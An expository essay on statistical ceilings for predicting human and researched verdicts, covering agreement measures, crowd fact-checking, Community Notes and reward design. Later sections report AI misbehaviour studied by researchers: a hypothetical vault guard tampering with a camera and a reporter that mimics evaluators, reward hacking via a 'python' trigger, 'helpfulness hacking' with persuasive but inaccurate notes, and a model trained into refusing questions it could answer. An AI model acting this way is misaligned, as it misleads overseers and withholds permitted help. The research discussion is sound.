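For three people, the probability is 0.7³ + 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.784. A predictor that gives the correct modal verdict on all 100 claims would therefore appear to be wrong on about nine of them. Closer splits need much larger panels. If 55% of researchers would say "true", the majority of a nine-person panel has only a 62% chance of saying "true".

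For the predictor with information about the documents, agreement with the majority falls from 0.72 with one researcher to 0.69 with three and 0.64 with nine. It falls because a larger panel is less likely to have a majority who found the document.

Small panels also make the single-verdict ceiling look too high if it is estimated as the share of the panel that gave the most common verdict, averaged over questions. With one verdict per question, this estimate is always 100%. With three verdicts on a refuted claim, the share is 100% when all three agree, which happens 37% of the time, and 67% otherwise. The average is 79%, but the true figure is 70%.

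Inoshita shows how much this can matter on GoEmotions, a collection of texts with an average of 3.4 emotion labels each. With the emotions grouped into seven classes, the estimated lowest possible error ranged from 26% to 39%, depending on the statistical method. The estimated share of one classifier's error that no model could avoid ranged from 38% to an impossible 103%. After allowing for the choice of method and for careless labelling, Inoshita considers it safe to claim only that at least about a third of that classifier's error was unavoidable.

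Pairwise agreement is easier to estimate, since two verdicts per question are enough for an unbiased estimate, and it puts limits on the ceiling. On a question with two possible verdicts, let m be the larger probability and A the probability that two researchers agree. Then A = m² + (1 − m)², which gives m = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2. Because this curve bends downwards, applying the formula to the average agreement over many questions gives an upper limit on the average of m. The average agreement itself is a lower limit. In the example, average agreement of 0.832 puts the ceiling between 0.832 and 0.907, and the true value is 0.88. Both limits apply to a predictor that knows each question's verdict distribution, but only the upper limit applies to one that sees just the question.

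### Correlations and kappa

Many studies ask people for ratings on a scale and report how strongly a model's scores correlate with the average rating. The highest correlation a model can reach depends on the reliability of that average, which is the expected correlation between the averages of two independent panels of the same size. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) derives this ceiling as follows.

Let Y be a panel's average rating of an item, and let M be the average over everyone who might have rated it. A perfect predictor reports M. Y differs from M only by chance, so the covariance of Y and M equals the variance of M, and

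Corr(Y, M) = √(Var(M) / Var(Y))

Two panels share M but have independent errors, so their averages correlate at Var(M) / Var(Y), which is the reliability. The ceiling for a predictor's correlation with one panel's average is the square root of the reliability. This is higher because a perfect predictor doesn't have the sampling error that a second panel has.

For single verdicts on the 100 claims, with "true" as 1 and "false" as 0, the variance of the true shares is 0.0216 and the variance of the verdicts is 0.1056. The reliability is therefore 0.20, and the ceiling is a correlation of 0.45, which is what a predictor would reach if it gave the true share for every claim exactly.

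Cumlin tested the formula on four collections of ratings by splitting the raters into two groups and using one group's ratings to predict the correlation between the two. For 4,974 speech clips, the predicted correlation was 0.798 and the actual correlation was 0.801. The worst match was for another set of speech clips, with a prediction of 0.258 and an actual correlation of 0.297. The method assumes that raters err independently. If every researcher reads the same misleading page, their shared mistake becomes part of M, and a predictor that matches M perfectly will repeat it.

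The highest possible correlation rises as more people rate each item. If single ratings have reliability r, the Spearman–Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of n ratings as nr / (1 + (n − 1)r). In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), people rated how safe images looked, and a single rating had a reliability of about 0.14. The highest possible correlation was 0.37 with one rating per image, 0.78 with ten and 0.87 with twenty.

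Researchers still sometimes leave out the square root. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026), a test of how well AI models predict the emotions that images evoke, treats the correlation between two halves of the rater pool as the limit for any model. For ratings of arousal in one collection, that correlation was 0.69. By the Spearman–Brown formula, the whole pool's average has a reliability of 0.82, and the ceiling is the square root of that, about 0.90. The paper reports that its best model falls well short of the lower limit on arousal, so the true gap is wider. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) also uses the reliability itself as the limit for an ideal model, whereas *SCRIBE* (2026), a study of word meaning, takes the square root.

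Base rates affect kappa here as they did for the two dog examiners. Two researchers agree on 83.2% of the 100 claims, but since 88% of their verdicts are "true", chance alone would produce 0.88² + 0.12² = 78.9% agreement. Their kappa is 0.20, but it would be 0.66 with the same 83.2% agreement if "true" and "false" were equally common.

Switching from accuracy to kappa can also reverse the ranking of two predictors. A predictor that always answers "true" has a kappa of 0 with a researcher's verdicts. The predictor that labels the 40 refuted claims "false" matches fewer verdicts (72%), but chance agreement for its mix of answers is 57.6%, so its kappa is 0.34. This second predictor does worse than a second researcher by accuracy but better by kappa, so a comparison with human agreement has to use the same measure for both.

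### The dispute over human agreement as an upper bound

Many researchers who build text-processing systems have treated agreement between annotators as the upper limit on a system's performance. In *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance* (2017), Boguslav and Cohen looked for the origin of this idea. They collected six explicit statements of it, some by prominent researchers, but neither they nor a professional literature search service could find a source that established it. They also found six papers describing 20 systems that scored higher than the annotators' agreement with each other. Among these systems, the median score was 0.84 and the median agreement was 0.75.

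One weakness of the comparison is that most of the papers reported the system's F1, while researchers often report agreement as kappa. Boguslav and Cohen note that the two are equivalent when chance agreement is close to zero, as when annotators mark phrases in a long text. They differ when people choose between a few labels, as in one of the six papers, on telling lies from truth in court testimony, where annotators' kappa was between 0.01 and 0.20. *Do machines dream of artificial agreement?* (Lindahl, 2022) discusses the same mismatch between F1 and agreement measures in collections of arguments.

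They also argued that the 20 cases were not noise, because scores and agreement were strongly correlated among them (0.81). This is weak evidence, since keeping only the systems that scored above the agreement figure would produce some correlation even if scores and agreement were unrelated.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, avoided these problems by simulating the annotators and using the same measure for both comparisons. Each item had a number x, drawn from a normal distribution, and two annotators independently labelled the item positive with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−x)). They trained a simple model on 1,000 items, half labelled by each annotator. On 100 new items, the annotators' agreement with each other had an average F1 of 0.58 and a kappa of 0.16, while the model's agreement with the annotators had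 an F1 of 0.67 and a kappa of about 0.35.

The ceiling formulas predict almost exactly these results, which means the model had learned nearly all there was to learn. For these probabilities, two annotators should agree 59% of the time, with a kappa of 0.17, and the best possible predictor should match one of them 67% of the time, with a kappa of 0.35.

The team then made the simulation more realistic. They gave the annotators different thresholds for a positive label, made them more consistent, had them use a second variable hidden from the model, and in some runs made the model's answers random too. The model beat human agreement in 46 of the 54 combinations. Different thresholds increased its lead, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than the annotators were to each other. It lost in the other eight combinations, which all included the hidden variable, and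 in seven of them its answers were also random.

The hidden variable matters most for researched verdicts, because a fast predictor doesn't see the evidence that researchers find. On many questions this evidence leads most researchers to the same answer, so human agreement can be far above anything the predictor could reach. Richie and colleagues expect models to beat human agreement more often as the models improve, but a better model can't recover information that neither the question nor its training supplied.

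They suggest that the belief in an upper bound has survived partly because most models did fall short of human agreement, and because model scores tend to be higher where human agreement is higher. The correlation between the two was 0.48 in their basic simulation. *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* started from the hypothesis that annotator agreement approximates an upper bound, and found three datasets where its classifiers came close to that level and three where a gap remained. Classifiers that stop improving near the level of human agreement fit the hypothesis, but they may have stopped because they had no more useful information to learn from.

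A more defensible version of the belief is that human agreement limits our ability to measure a system's performance, which is how Resnik and Lin put it in a statement collected by Boguslav and Cohen. If people barely agree, a high score against their labels doesn't establish much. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026) found a kappa of 0.17 between human annotators and concluded that this "caps everything", since nobody can validate a judge against a standard that doesn't exist. But all the models it tested agreed with an expert slightly more closely than the humans agreed with each other. The low agreement was therefore a good reason to distrust the labels, but it didn't set a numerical limit on the models' scores.

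### Crowds compared with fact-checkers

Two studies of crowdsourced fact-checking compared quick judgments with researched verdicts, and their results seem to contradict each other. *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds* (Allen, Arechar and colleagues, 2021) used 207 articles that Facebook's algorithms had selected as candidates for fact-checking. Three professional fact-checkers researched each article online for up to 30 minutes. The study also recruited 1,128 Americans online, who rated articles in about 36 seconds per article. They read only the headline and opening sentence, though half of them also saw the publisher.

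The fact-checkers' accuracy ratings had an average pairwise correlation of 0.62. When they had to choose between "true", "misleading", "false" and "can't tell", all three agreed on 49.3% of the articles, two agreed on 42.0%, and all three differed on 8.7%. Two randomly chosen checkers therefore agreed 49.3% + 42.0% / 3 = 63% of the time. On average, 80% of the panel chose the most common category, but with only three checkers, this overstates how often a predictor could match one checker. The best possible predictor of one checker's category would probably be right between 63% and 80% of the time.

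When 22 people who could see the publisher rated each article, their average rating correlated at 0.66 with the fact-checkers' average. This was significantly higher than the 0.62 correlation between individual fact-checkers. Allen and colleagues concluded that a small crowd can match the performance of fact-checkers who do research.

The two correlations have different targets, however. The crowd had to match the average of three fact-checkers' ratings, which is less noisy than one checker's rating. By the Spearman–Brown formula, that average has a reliability of 0.83, so a perfect predictor would correlate with it at 0.91. If the three checkers' ratings are about equally spread out, a crowd that correlates at 0.66 with their average would correlate at only about 0.57 with a single checker, slightly less than another checker does. Four journalists who checked the same articles are a fairer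 human comparison, and their average correlated at 0.81 with the fact-checkers' average. The crowd's 0.66 is good for people who had read only a headline, but it is well below the maximum of 0.91.

The study also used the crowd's ratings to predict whether the fact-checkers' most common verdict was "true". With a crowd of 26 people who could see the publisher, a randomly chosen "true" article got a higher rating than a randomly chosen other article 86% of the time. This figure was 90% to 92% for articles on which the fact-checkers were unanimous and 74% to 78% for articles on which they disagreed. The drop may be partly because different fact-checkers could easily have reversed a two-to-one majority. But articles that divide fact-checkers are probably also harder for the crowd.

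Godel, Sanderson and colleagues (2021) reached a more pessimistic conclusion in *Moderating with the Mob*. They collected 12,883 judgments of 135 popular news stories within 72 hours of publication. About 90 ordinary Americans and six professional fact-checkers judged each story, and the team combined the ordinary people's answers into crowds of up to 25, according to *Can Ordinary Users Effectively Fact Check Fake News in Real Time?*, a summary by CSMaP, the New York University centre that ran the study.

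*A Modest Ox* (Sanderson and Tucker, 2021) uses the fact-checkers' most common verdict as the target. As a benchmark, it reports that one fact-checker agreed with the most common verdict of the others 72.8% of the time. Crowds that simply voted stayed below 63%, and crowds of people with high political knowledge reached 64%. The best machine learning models, which took the crowd's answers as input, reached 68%, against a benchmark of 69.4% for the articles used in that test.

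A predictor can also exceed these benchmarks. If 70% of researchers would say "true" about a story, one researcher matches the majority of five others 63% of the time, while a predictor that always gives the modal verdict matches it 84% of the time. This makes the negative result stronger, because the voting crowds fell short of a level that a good predictor could exceed. It also weakens the positive result from Allen and colleagues, whose crowd only had to reach a benchmark well below the highest agreement possible. The two studies therefore disagree less than their conclusions suggest.

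Differences in the articles probably explain much of the remaining disagreement. Godel and colleagues took all their stories from low-quality sources, and Sanderson and Tucker report unpublished evidence that people judge such stories less well than mainstream news. The crowds in the study by Godel and colleagues also read whole articles, which can affect judgments differently from reading headlines. Many of the articles in the other study were months or years old, so their accuracy was well established. Within 72 hours of publication, the document that would refute a story may not exist yet, in which case even the full-information verdict could change later.

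## Choosing the target for the use

In the running example, a predictor that answers "true" to all 100 claims matches single verdicts as often as any predictor can, but 40 of its answers are wrong when judged against all the evidence. Whether it is a good predictor depends on how people will use its answers.

| Use | Target |
|---|---|
| Forecasting one reviewer's verdict | That single verdict, as a probability |
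| Reproducing a panel's ruling | The ruling under the panel's own rule (for a large panel that votes by majority, the modal verdict) |
| Giving an answer in place of research | The full-information verdict, as a probability |
| Deciding whether research is worth paying for | The full-information verdict and the verdict distribution together |
| Rewarding another AI system during its training | The full-information verdict |

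### Forecasting one review

An author whose article is going to a fact-checker may want to know what the fact-checker will conclude. The target is then that single verdict, and the forecast should be a probability because the fact-checker could decide either way. Evidence that the fact-checker will probably miss should barely affect the forecast.

The social network X runs a forecasting system of this kind on a large scale. Volunteers write "Community Notes" that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Since September 2025, AI systems have also been able to propose notes. *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest of these, the Community Writer. It has to forecast ratings because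 X limits how many notes an AI system may submit. The limit rises with the system's hit rate, which is its helpful notes minus its unhelpful ones, as a share of all its notes. A hit rate of 10% allows 50 notes a day, and 20% allows 500.

One of the Community Writer's models predicts whether a post will ever get a note that raters find helpful. It let through only 17% of the posts in the largest feed, including about three-quarters of the feed's posts that had successful human-written notes. Other models predict how raters will react to a draft, and another deletes notes that are likely to fail, sometimes after only three ratings. In June 2026 the Community Writer produced 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of the successful ones, while using 22% of the volunteers' ratings.

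The full-information verdict would be a poor target here. A note needs about ten ratings to succeed, so an accurate note on a post that few people see will fail, and a good forecast has to reflect that.

A forecast of what reviewers will conclude should include their mistakes, so a predictor trained this way needs to learn them. Learning them causes harm only when somebody reads an 88% chance that a reviewer will say "true" as an 88% chance that the claim is true.

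### The 2018 experiment

Evans and colleagues also tried to predict individual people's answers. They collected about 25,000 judgments from more than 800 people, mainly volunteers who wanted to get better at estimating probabilities. In the Fermi task, people judged without looking anything up whether one quantity was smaller than another, such as whether a blue whale weighs less than 50,000 kg. In the PolitiFact task, they judged whether a political statement was true and could search the web.

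Each person gave a probability three times. In the Fermi task, people had 15 seconds to give a first answer, up to 60 more seconds to revise it, and up to another 180 seconds to revise it again. The limits for PolitiFact were 30, 90 and 360 seconds, so a "slow" judgment of a political claim followed at most eight minutes of work. Ought thought that real slow judgments could take five hours.

The team then tested how well various methods predicted the slow answers. It scored each method by the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the one the person gave, so a lower score is better. PolitiFact's rulings served as the correct answers to the political questions.

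| Prediction | PolitiFact | Fermi |
|---|---|---|
| The correct answer, with full confidence | 0.242 | 0.216 |
| Always 50% | 0.137 | 0.138 |
| Best ordinary method | 0.123 | 0.098 |
| People's average answer, given the correct one | 0.112 | 0.111 |

Predicting the correct answer with full confidence did far worse than always predicting 50%. This is because people gave probabilities, and squared error can be high when a prediction is much more confident than the person was, even if it is on the right side. If a statement is true and someone gives it a 70% probability, a prediction of 100% has a squared error of 0.09, while a prediction of 50% has a squared error of 0.04.

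The published errors are enough to work out how confident people were on average. Let a be the probability a person gave to the correct answer. The fully confident prediction has an error of (1 − a)², and the 50% prediction has an error of (a − 0.5)². The first error minus the second is 0.75 − a. For PolitiFact, the two average errors differ by 0.105, so the average of a was about 0.645, which means that people on average leaned towards the correct answer but were far from certain.

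The experiment shows that the truth and a person's judgment are different targets, and that a perfect predictor of one can score badly on the other. The truth can still help predict people's judgments, since the lowest PolitiFact error came from moderating the correct answer to match people's average confidence. We can't tell from the experiment how the methods would have ranked if people had answered only "true" or "false". It also has no bearing on which target to choose when somebody wants an answer rather than a forecast.

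The best ordinary method pooled other people's answers to the same question, ignoring the question's wording and who was answering. It could not predict answers to a question that nobody had answered, so it wasn't a fast predictor in the sense used here. On the Fermi task it did better than the method that used the correct answer, presumably because other people's answers reveal shared mistakes.

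Evans and colleagues concluded that their data were unlikely to be a good test of methods for predicting slow judgments. Fast and slow judgments were too similar. This makes it hard to interpret the apparently encouraging result that removing 97% of the slow judgments from the training data raised the best PolitiFact error only from 0.123 to 0.127. Differences between people were also hard to distinguish from noise. The team couldn't rule out that the best two-thirds of participants in the Fermi task were all equally skilled, so there was little to gain from modelling individuals. With fewer than 2,500 questions per task, the language models they tried overfitted, learning peculiarities of the training questions that didn't carry over to new ones. The team recommended choosing tasks that need more research, collecting more answers from each person, and asking for richer answers than a single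 probability.

### Reproducing a panel's ruling

Someone who wants to know how a panel will rule needs to predict the ruling itself, which depends on the panel's size and voting rule. If 70% of researchers would say "true", a panel of three will say "true" 78% of the time if it votes by majority, but only 34% of the time (0.7³) if the vote must be unanimous.

One approach is to predict the verdict distribution and then apply whatever rule the panel uses. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, propose something similar for Community Notes, where a simple majority isn't enough. X's algorithm models the rating that user u gives to note n as

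r_un = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, and i_u is how generous this user is. The product f_u · f_n captures how well the note suits the user's viewpoint. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's appeal across viewpoints, and X uses it to decide whether to show the note. If only one political side likes a note, f_u · f_n accounts for most of the support, and i_n stays low. Li and colleagues suggest training a model to predict how different types of users would rate a note, then calculating i_n from the predicted ratings.

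This approach can go wrong when the predictor can't tell questions apart. In the running example, its best forecast is an 88% chance of "true" for every claim. Applying the formula for a three-person majority to 0.88 gives 96%, but the correct figure is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.784 = 91%. The formula is valid only if the three verdicts are independent. They aren't independent to someone who can't tell which claims are refuted, because one "false" verdict means that the claim must be among the 40, so the other two researchers are more likely to say "false" too.

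A model trained on the rulings of three-person panels would output 91%. Predicting the rulings directly is therefore safer when the rule is fixed and there are plenty of past rulings. The Community Writer, for example, directly predicts whether a post will get a helpful note. Predicting individual verdicts is more useful when the rule may change or there are few past rulings.

On the refuted claims, a panel's majority is right less often than a single researcher. This is a good reason not to treat the panel's ruling as the correct answer, but it doesn't matter to someone who only needs to predict the ruling.

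### Giving an answer in place of research

When nobody will do any research after reading the prediction, the reader needs to know what the evidence supports. Suppose a newspaper has to decide whether to publish each of the 100 claims, and assume the full-information verdicts are correct. Publishing a false claim causes a loss of 10, and withholding a true one causes a loss of 5. If p is the probability that a claim is false, the expected loss is 10p from publishing it and 5(1 − p) from withholding it, so publishing is better when p is below one third.

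| Probability of "false" | Expected cost of publishing | Expected cost of withholding |
|---|---|---|
| 12%, from a forecast of verdicts | 1.2 | 4.4 |
| 40%, from the full-information verdicts | 4.0 | 3.0 |

A newspaper that uses the 12% will publish everything and expect to lose 120 in total. It will actually lose 400, but it would have lost 300 by withholding everything.

The 12% is a correct forecast of verdicts, since researchers do say "false" 12% of the time. More verdicts or better calibration would only confirm it. If the newspaper knew that researchers find a refuting document for 30% of false claims, it could divide 0.12 by 0.3 and get the correct 40%. But it can't learn that rate from single verdicts, because they would look the same if only 12% of claims were false and every researcher found the evidence against them.

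Training the predictor to match what a researcher would say does not make it an adequate replacement for the researcher the newspaper would otherwise have relied on, because a researcher sometimes finds the document and the predictor never does. If the newspaper sent each claim to one researcher and followed the verdicts, it would publish 28 false claims and withhold no true ones, for a loss of 280.

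### Deciding whether research is worth paying for

Withholding a claim without research has an expected loss of 3.0. That researcher reduces it to 2.8, so one search is worth 0.2. The gain is small because a "true" verdict isn't very informative. Researchers say "true" about 88 claims, of which 28 are false, so the verdict lowers the probability of falsehood only from 40% to 32%. That is just below one third, so publishing has a slightly lower expected loss than withholding (3.18 against 3.41).

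A second independent search saves more than the first. Both researchers miss the document on 40 × 0.7² = 19.6 claims, so the expected cost falls to 1.96, a further saving of 0.84. A newspaper that considers one search at a time may therefore stop too early. If each search costs 0.5, a single search saves less than it costs. But a plan of up to four searches, ending once someone finds the document, costs about 1.7 on average and saves 2.0.

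This calculation needs both the probability that the claim is false and the probability that a researcher would discover that it is false. A newspaper that had only the forecast of verdicts, and treated each verdict as the truth, would get the values badly wrong, putting the first search at 1.2 and the second at zero.

*Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) uses the same principle to decide when an AI agent should ask its user a question. The method compares the expected benefit of asking with the effort it demands of the user, so unlike a fixed confidence threshold, it can take the stakes into account.

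A simpler approach is to predict how much experts will disagree and get a second opinion where disagreement is likely. Raghu, Blumer and colleagues (2018) did this with medical images in *Direct Uncertainty Prediction for Medical Second Opinions*. They found that training a model to predict disagreement directly worked better than training it to predict diagnoses and deriving the disagreement from its probabilities. The running example illustrates one possible reason. A predictor that reports 88% "true" for every claim implies that two researchers will disagree 2 × 0.88 × 0.12 = 21% of the time, but they actually disagree on 17% of claims. The derived figure is too high because it counts differences between claims as disagreement about the same claim.

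Low predicted disagreement doesn't mean a claim is safe, because researchers also agree when nearly all of them miss the document. In that case, another ordinary search would add little, but sending someone to the archive might be well worth the money.

An AI agent that can estimate the value of more research may still not act on the estimate. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) tested agents whose searches kept returning useless results. At 595 points where Llama-3.1-8B's own reports favoured answering immediately, it answered only 32 times. Among the small models tested, answering at such points succeeded 15–17% of the time, compared with at most 7% for searching further. The agents reliably followed their own judgments about when to stop only when the software around them enforced it. Whoever pays for the research should probably put the stopping rule in that software too.

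### The human simulator and the direct translator

A language model may have read the archived document during its original training and could then give the full-information verdict without searching. Training it to match researchers' verdicts penalises it for doing so. On the 100 claims, a model that gives the full-information verdict with full confidence has an expected Brier score of 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 against single verdicts. A model that recognises the refuted claims but reports a 70% chance of "true" for them gets a better score, 0.084.

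*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, treats this as a central problem in AI alignment. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what a camera will show after a series of actions, and people judge from the predicted video whether the diamond is safe. Some actions would tamper with the camera so that the diamond still appears to be there after somebody has stolen it. To predict the video correctly, the system must in some way represent the tampering. The developers therefore train a second component, the reporter, to answer questions about what is really happening, using cases that people can judge for themselves.

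The training could produce either of two reporters. A direct translator expresses in human terms what the system has worked out about the vault. A human simulator gives the answer that a person watching the video would believe. Both give the same answers whenever people judge correctly, so correct labels can't distinguish them. They give different answers when the camera misleads people, which is when the developers need the reporter. If the people who label the data make a mistake, the human simulator fits the data better because it reproduces the mistake.

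Researched verdicts are often wrong. In the running example, 28 of the 100 expected labels are wrong, so training clearly favours the human simulator.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) proved two theorems about robustly capable AI systems, which get the highest possible expected reward however their environment changes. First, if an evaluator's mistakes during training follow a pattern that the system can learn, every robustly capable system will simulate the evaluator instead of answering honestly. Second, if the evaluator makes no mistakes during training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that has no preference among robustly capable systems may still produce one that simulates the evaluator.

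The first theorem follows closely from the definitions, since a system that always maximises its agreement with a fallible evaluator has to copy the evaluator's mistakes. But real models aren't optimal in every environment. The second theorem establishes that a simulator is possible, but not how likely it is, and it doesn't rule out training methods that examine a model's internal workings as well as its answers. In experiments by Burns and colleagues in 2023, strong models trained on the labels of weaker ones avoided some, but not all, of the errors in those labels.

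Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) gave an early demonstration of the general problem with *TruthfulQA*, a set of 817 questions that some people answer wrongly because of a common misconception. They defined an imitative falsehood as a false answer that is highly likely given the text a model learned from. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the largest GPT-3 model predicted seven years of bad luck, while a smaller version said the mirror would shatter. The best model was truthful on 58% of the questions, compared with 94% for a person with internet access, and the largest models were generally the least truthful.

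Part of that gap arose because the team discarded many questions that GPT-3 consistently got right. The results are also specific to models of that period. By 2024 the concern had changed, and *Safetywashing* (2024) asked whether benchmarks such as TruthfulQA merely track a model's general capability. But Lin and colleagues' explanation still applies to researched verdicts. A model that learns to reproduce what people say will also reproduce their common mistakes, and it can reproduce more of them as it gets better at the task.

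### Scarce labels

The main argument for training on ordinary verdicts anyway is that full-information labels are scarce and hard to audit. TruthfulQA shows why auditing is hard. One outside researcher disagreed with 7% of a sample of its reference answers, and Lin and colleagues marked 6% of a second outside researcher's answers as false. They suspected that the outside researchers had made some of the mistakes, but settling the matter would have required more research on each disputed question.

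Labels are often wrong even where answers are easier to check than political claims. Gupta and Joshi (2026), in *Checking the Checkers*, reviewed 58 studies of automatically graded AI training, mostly in mathematics and programming. They report errors in about 20% of the labels in one collection of graded mathematical reasoning and in 62% of a sample of database tasks. A "full-information" label for a political claim is unlikely to be more reliable.

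This is a strong argument against relying only on full-information labels, but it doesn't make ordinary verdicts correct. A small number of careful labels can show how far the forecasts are from what the evidence supports. If 40% of claims are false, thoroughly researching 100 randomly chosen ones would estimate that rate with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. That is enough to reject the newspaper's 12%, though it would take about 400 claims to be reasonably sure that the rate is above one third. If even 100 claims are too many to research, the honest course is to present the output as a forecast of what researchers would conclude.

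Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, suggest a way to get more out of imperfect labels. During training, each example includes a description of the evaluator who gave the feedback. When people use the model, they describe an ideal evaluator instead. For researched verdicts, the description might be "one person, twenty minutes of searching" in training and "a careful judge with all the evidence" in use.

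In their first experiment, they trained a model on politically slanted articles labelled with the slant, then asked it for unbiased ones. It was even-handed 65% of the time, compared with 50% for a model trained on the same articles without labels. The original model, without training on the articles, was even-handed 82% of the time, so the labels prevented slightly less than half of the drop. In the second experiment, the reward encouraged a model to agree with wrong answers to addition problems. Labels describing how easily the evaluator could be swayed reduced false agreement from 48% to 22% on average, but three of the nine runs failed to learn the intended behaviour.

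These are small experiments on tasks where the original model already had the relevant knowledge. A description of an ideal evaluator might help a model use a document it has read, but it can't provide the information in a document the model has never seen.

### Rewarding another AI system

Evans described an agent that takes whichever action people would approve of most after slow judgment. A fast predictor could supply the predicted approval as a reward throughout the agent's training. Errors matter more in this use than in the others, because training pushes the agent towards whatever the predictor scores highly, including actions it scores highly by mistake.

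Gupta and Joshi found that the type of error matters more than how often it occurs. They use a quantity J, the probability that a right answer earns the reward minus the probability that a wrong answer does. With random errors, learning slows as J approaches zero and goes in the wrong direction when J is negative. Models can tolerate a lot of random error. In one study, reversing the rewards on 40% of the questions lowered a model's final score on a mathematics test only from 76% to 72%. Errors that a model can learn to trigger are far more damaging. When a grader wrongly rewarded answers containing the word "python", another model's success rate fell from 86% to 0.6%.

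Researchers' mistakes are systematic. If an agent is rewarded for matching a researcher's verdict on a refuted claim, the right answer earns the reward 30% of the time and the wrong answer 70% of the time, so J is −0.4. Reversed rewards on unrelated questions may largely cancel out, as they did in the mathematics study. But the refuted claims are all contradicted by an obscure document that most people miss, and an agent may learn to recognise such claims. If it can also choose what to assert, it will earn more reward from falsehoods that are hard to refute than from ones that a quick search exposes.

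Li and colleagues warn of a similar problem, "helpfulness hacking", in Community Notes. If helpfulness and accuracy aren't perfectly correlated, AI systems that maximise helpfulness ratings may learn to write persuasive but inaccurate notes. Miller and colleagues measure the Community Writer by its ratings, views and speed, so their results can't show whether this is happening. They cite a study that found 97% of a sample of notes about COVID-19 and vaccines to be accurate, but that study appeared before AI systems could submit notes.

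Yue and Vance (2026), in *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, show how a grader's mistakes about one kind of question can spread. They trained small language models to answer factual questions or say "I don't know". Another language model judged which answers were correct, and the intended reward was 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for "I don't know" and 0 for a wrong answer. A strict judge rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about the capitals of former states, such as Yugoslavia. Afterwards, one of the trained models refused to answer 98% of new questions of this kind that it had previously got right. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it gave the correct capital for 94% of the questions it had refused, so the training had changed what it reported but left its knowledge almost intact.

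Replacing the judge with a majority vote of five judges didn't help, because they had the same doubts. The two models trained on the majority's verdicts still refused to answer questions about 85% and 95% of the former capitals they had known. Similarly, rewarding an agent based on the most common verdict wouldn't correct for a document that most researchers miss.

But Yue and Vance also provide the best evidence against spending much on full-information labels for this use. Training with the correct answers improved only about one answer in a hundred on new questions. Rewarding a model for matching the most common of its own earlier answers, which needs no labels, worked almost as well. On these questions, the grader's knowledge made little difference as long as the grader had no systematic bias.

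The models in those experiments couldn't search, so a better reward could mainly teach them when to rely on what they had already learned. An agent learning to do research can find new evidence, so its reward has to be higher when it finds the archived document than when it misses it. Before training, the agent's most common answer to each of the 100 claims would probably be "true", since they all look true. A reward based on that answer, or on researchers' usual verdict, would penalise the agent for finding the document and correctly answering "false".

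## Estimating the verdict that all the evidence would support

Several of these uses call for the full-information verdict. Nobody can observe it, because nobody can be sure of having seen all the evidence. A trainer can approximate it by merging what several researchers found, and can estimate how much they all missed. If the trainer has only the researchers' separate answers, it is sometimes possible to infer what they would have concluded together.

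### Pooling what several researchers found

Pooling starts like the search stage of the two-stage experiment. The trainer then merges the researchers' evidence sets into one pool, and new judges give verdicts based on all of it.

For each of the 40 refuted claims in the running example, a researcher has a 0.3 probability of finding the decisive document. The pooled evidence from n researchers contains it with probability 1 − 0.7ⁿ, since one find is enough. The majority verdict among the same researchers is "false" only if more than half of them found it.

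| Researchers | Probability that the pool contains the document | Probability that the majority says "false" |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.22 |
| 5 | 0.83 | 0.16 |
| 9 | 0.96 | 0.10 |

Pooling becomes more accurate as researchers are added, while voting becomes less accurate. With five researchers per claim, pooling would label about 93 of the 100 claims correctly and voting about 67. With nine, pooling would label about 98 correctly and voting about 64.

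These numbers apply only if every document is equally easy to find. Suppose instead that 20 of the documents are online, where each researcher has a 0.6 probability of finding each one, and the other 20 are in a paper archive that no researcher visits. The average probability is still 0.3, but five researchers would find only about half the documents, and fifty would find almost no more. Sending one person to the archive would help more than adding forty-five who search the web.

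### What TREC learned about pools

The longest experience with pooling comes from the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run since 1991 to compare search systems. The organisers need to know which documents are relevant to each topic, but the collections are too large for anyone to read in full. *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024) describes how they choose which documents to check. Each system submits a ranked list of documents, the organisers merge the top documents from each list into a pool, and the person who created the topic reads everything in the pool. Documents outside the pool count as irrelevant.

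For TREC-8, in 1999, the organisers pooled the top 100 documents from each of 71 lists. Assessors made 86,830 judgments on 50 topics, from a collection of about 525,000 documents. *Can Old TREC Collections Reliably Evaluate Modern Neural Retrieval Models?* (Voorhees, Soboroff and Lin, 2022) checked how much these pools had missed. It built new pools from five newly produced lists, three of them from neural systems, and 52 old lists that the original pools had left out. New assessors found 158 (4%) of the 3,842 previously unjudged documents relevant, and for 18 of the topics they found none. Adding these documents hardly changed the ranking of the systems.

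This is good evidence that a large and varied pool misses little that matters for comparing search systems, but weaker evidence that it misses little that matters for verdicts. A system's score is an average over many topics and documents, so a few missing documents barely affect it, whereas a verdict can depend on a single document. *How Reliable are the Results of Large-Scale Information Retrieval Experiments?* (Zobel, 1998) found the comparisons between TREC systems reliable even though the pools had probably missed many relevant documents. The missing documents can also be concentrated in a few topics. A NIST slide describes the additional relevant documents found in earlier checks as "highly skewed across topics", so a pool with good average coverage may still cover some questions poorly.

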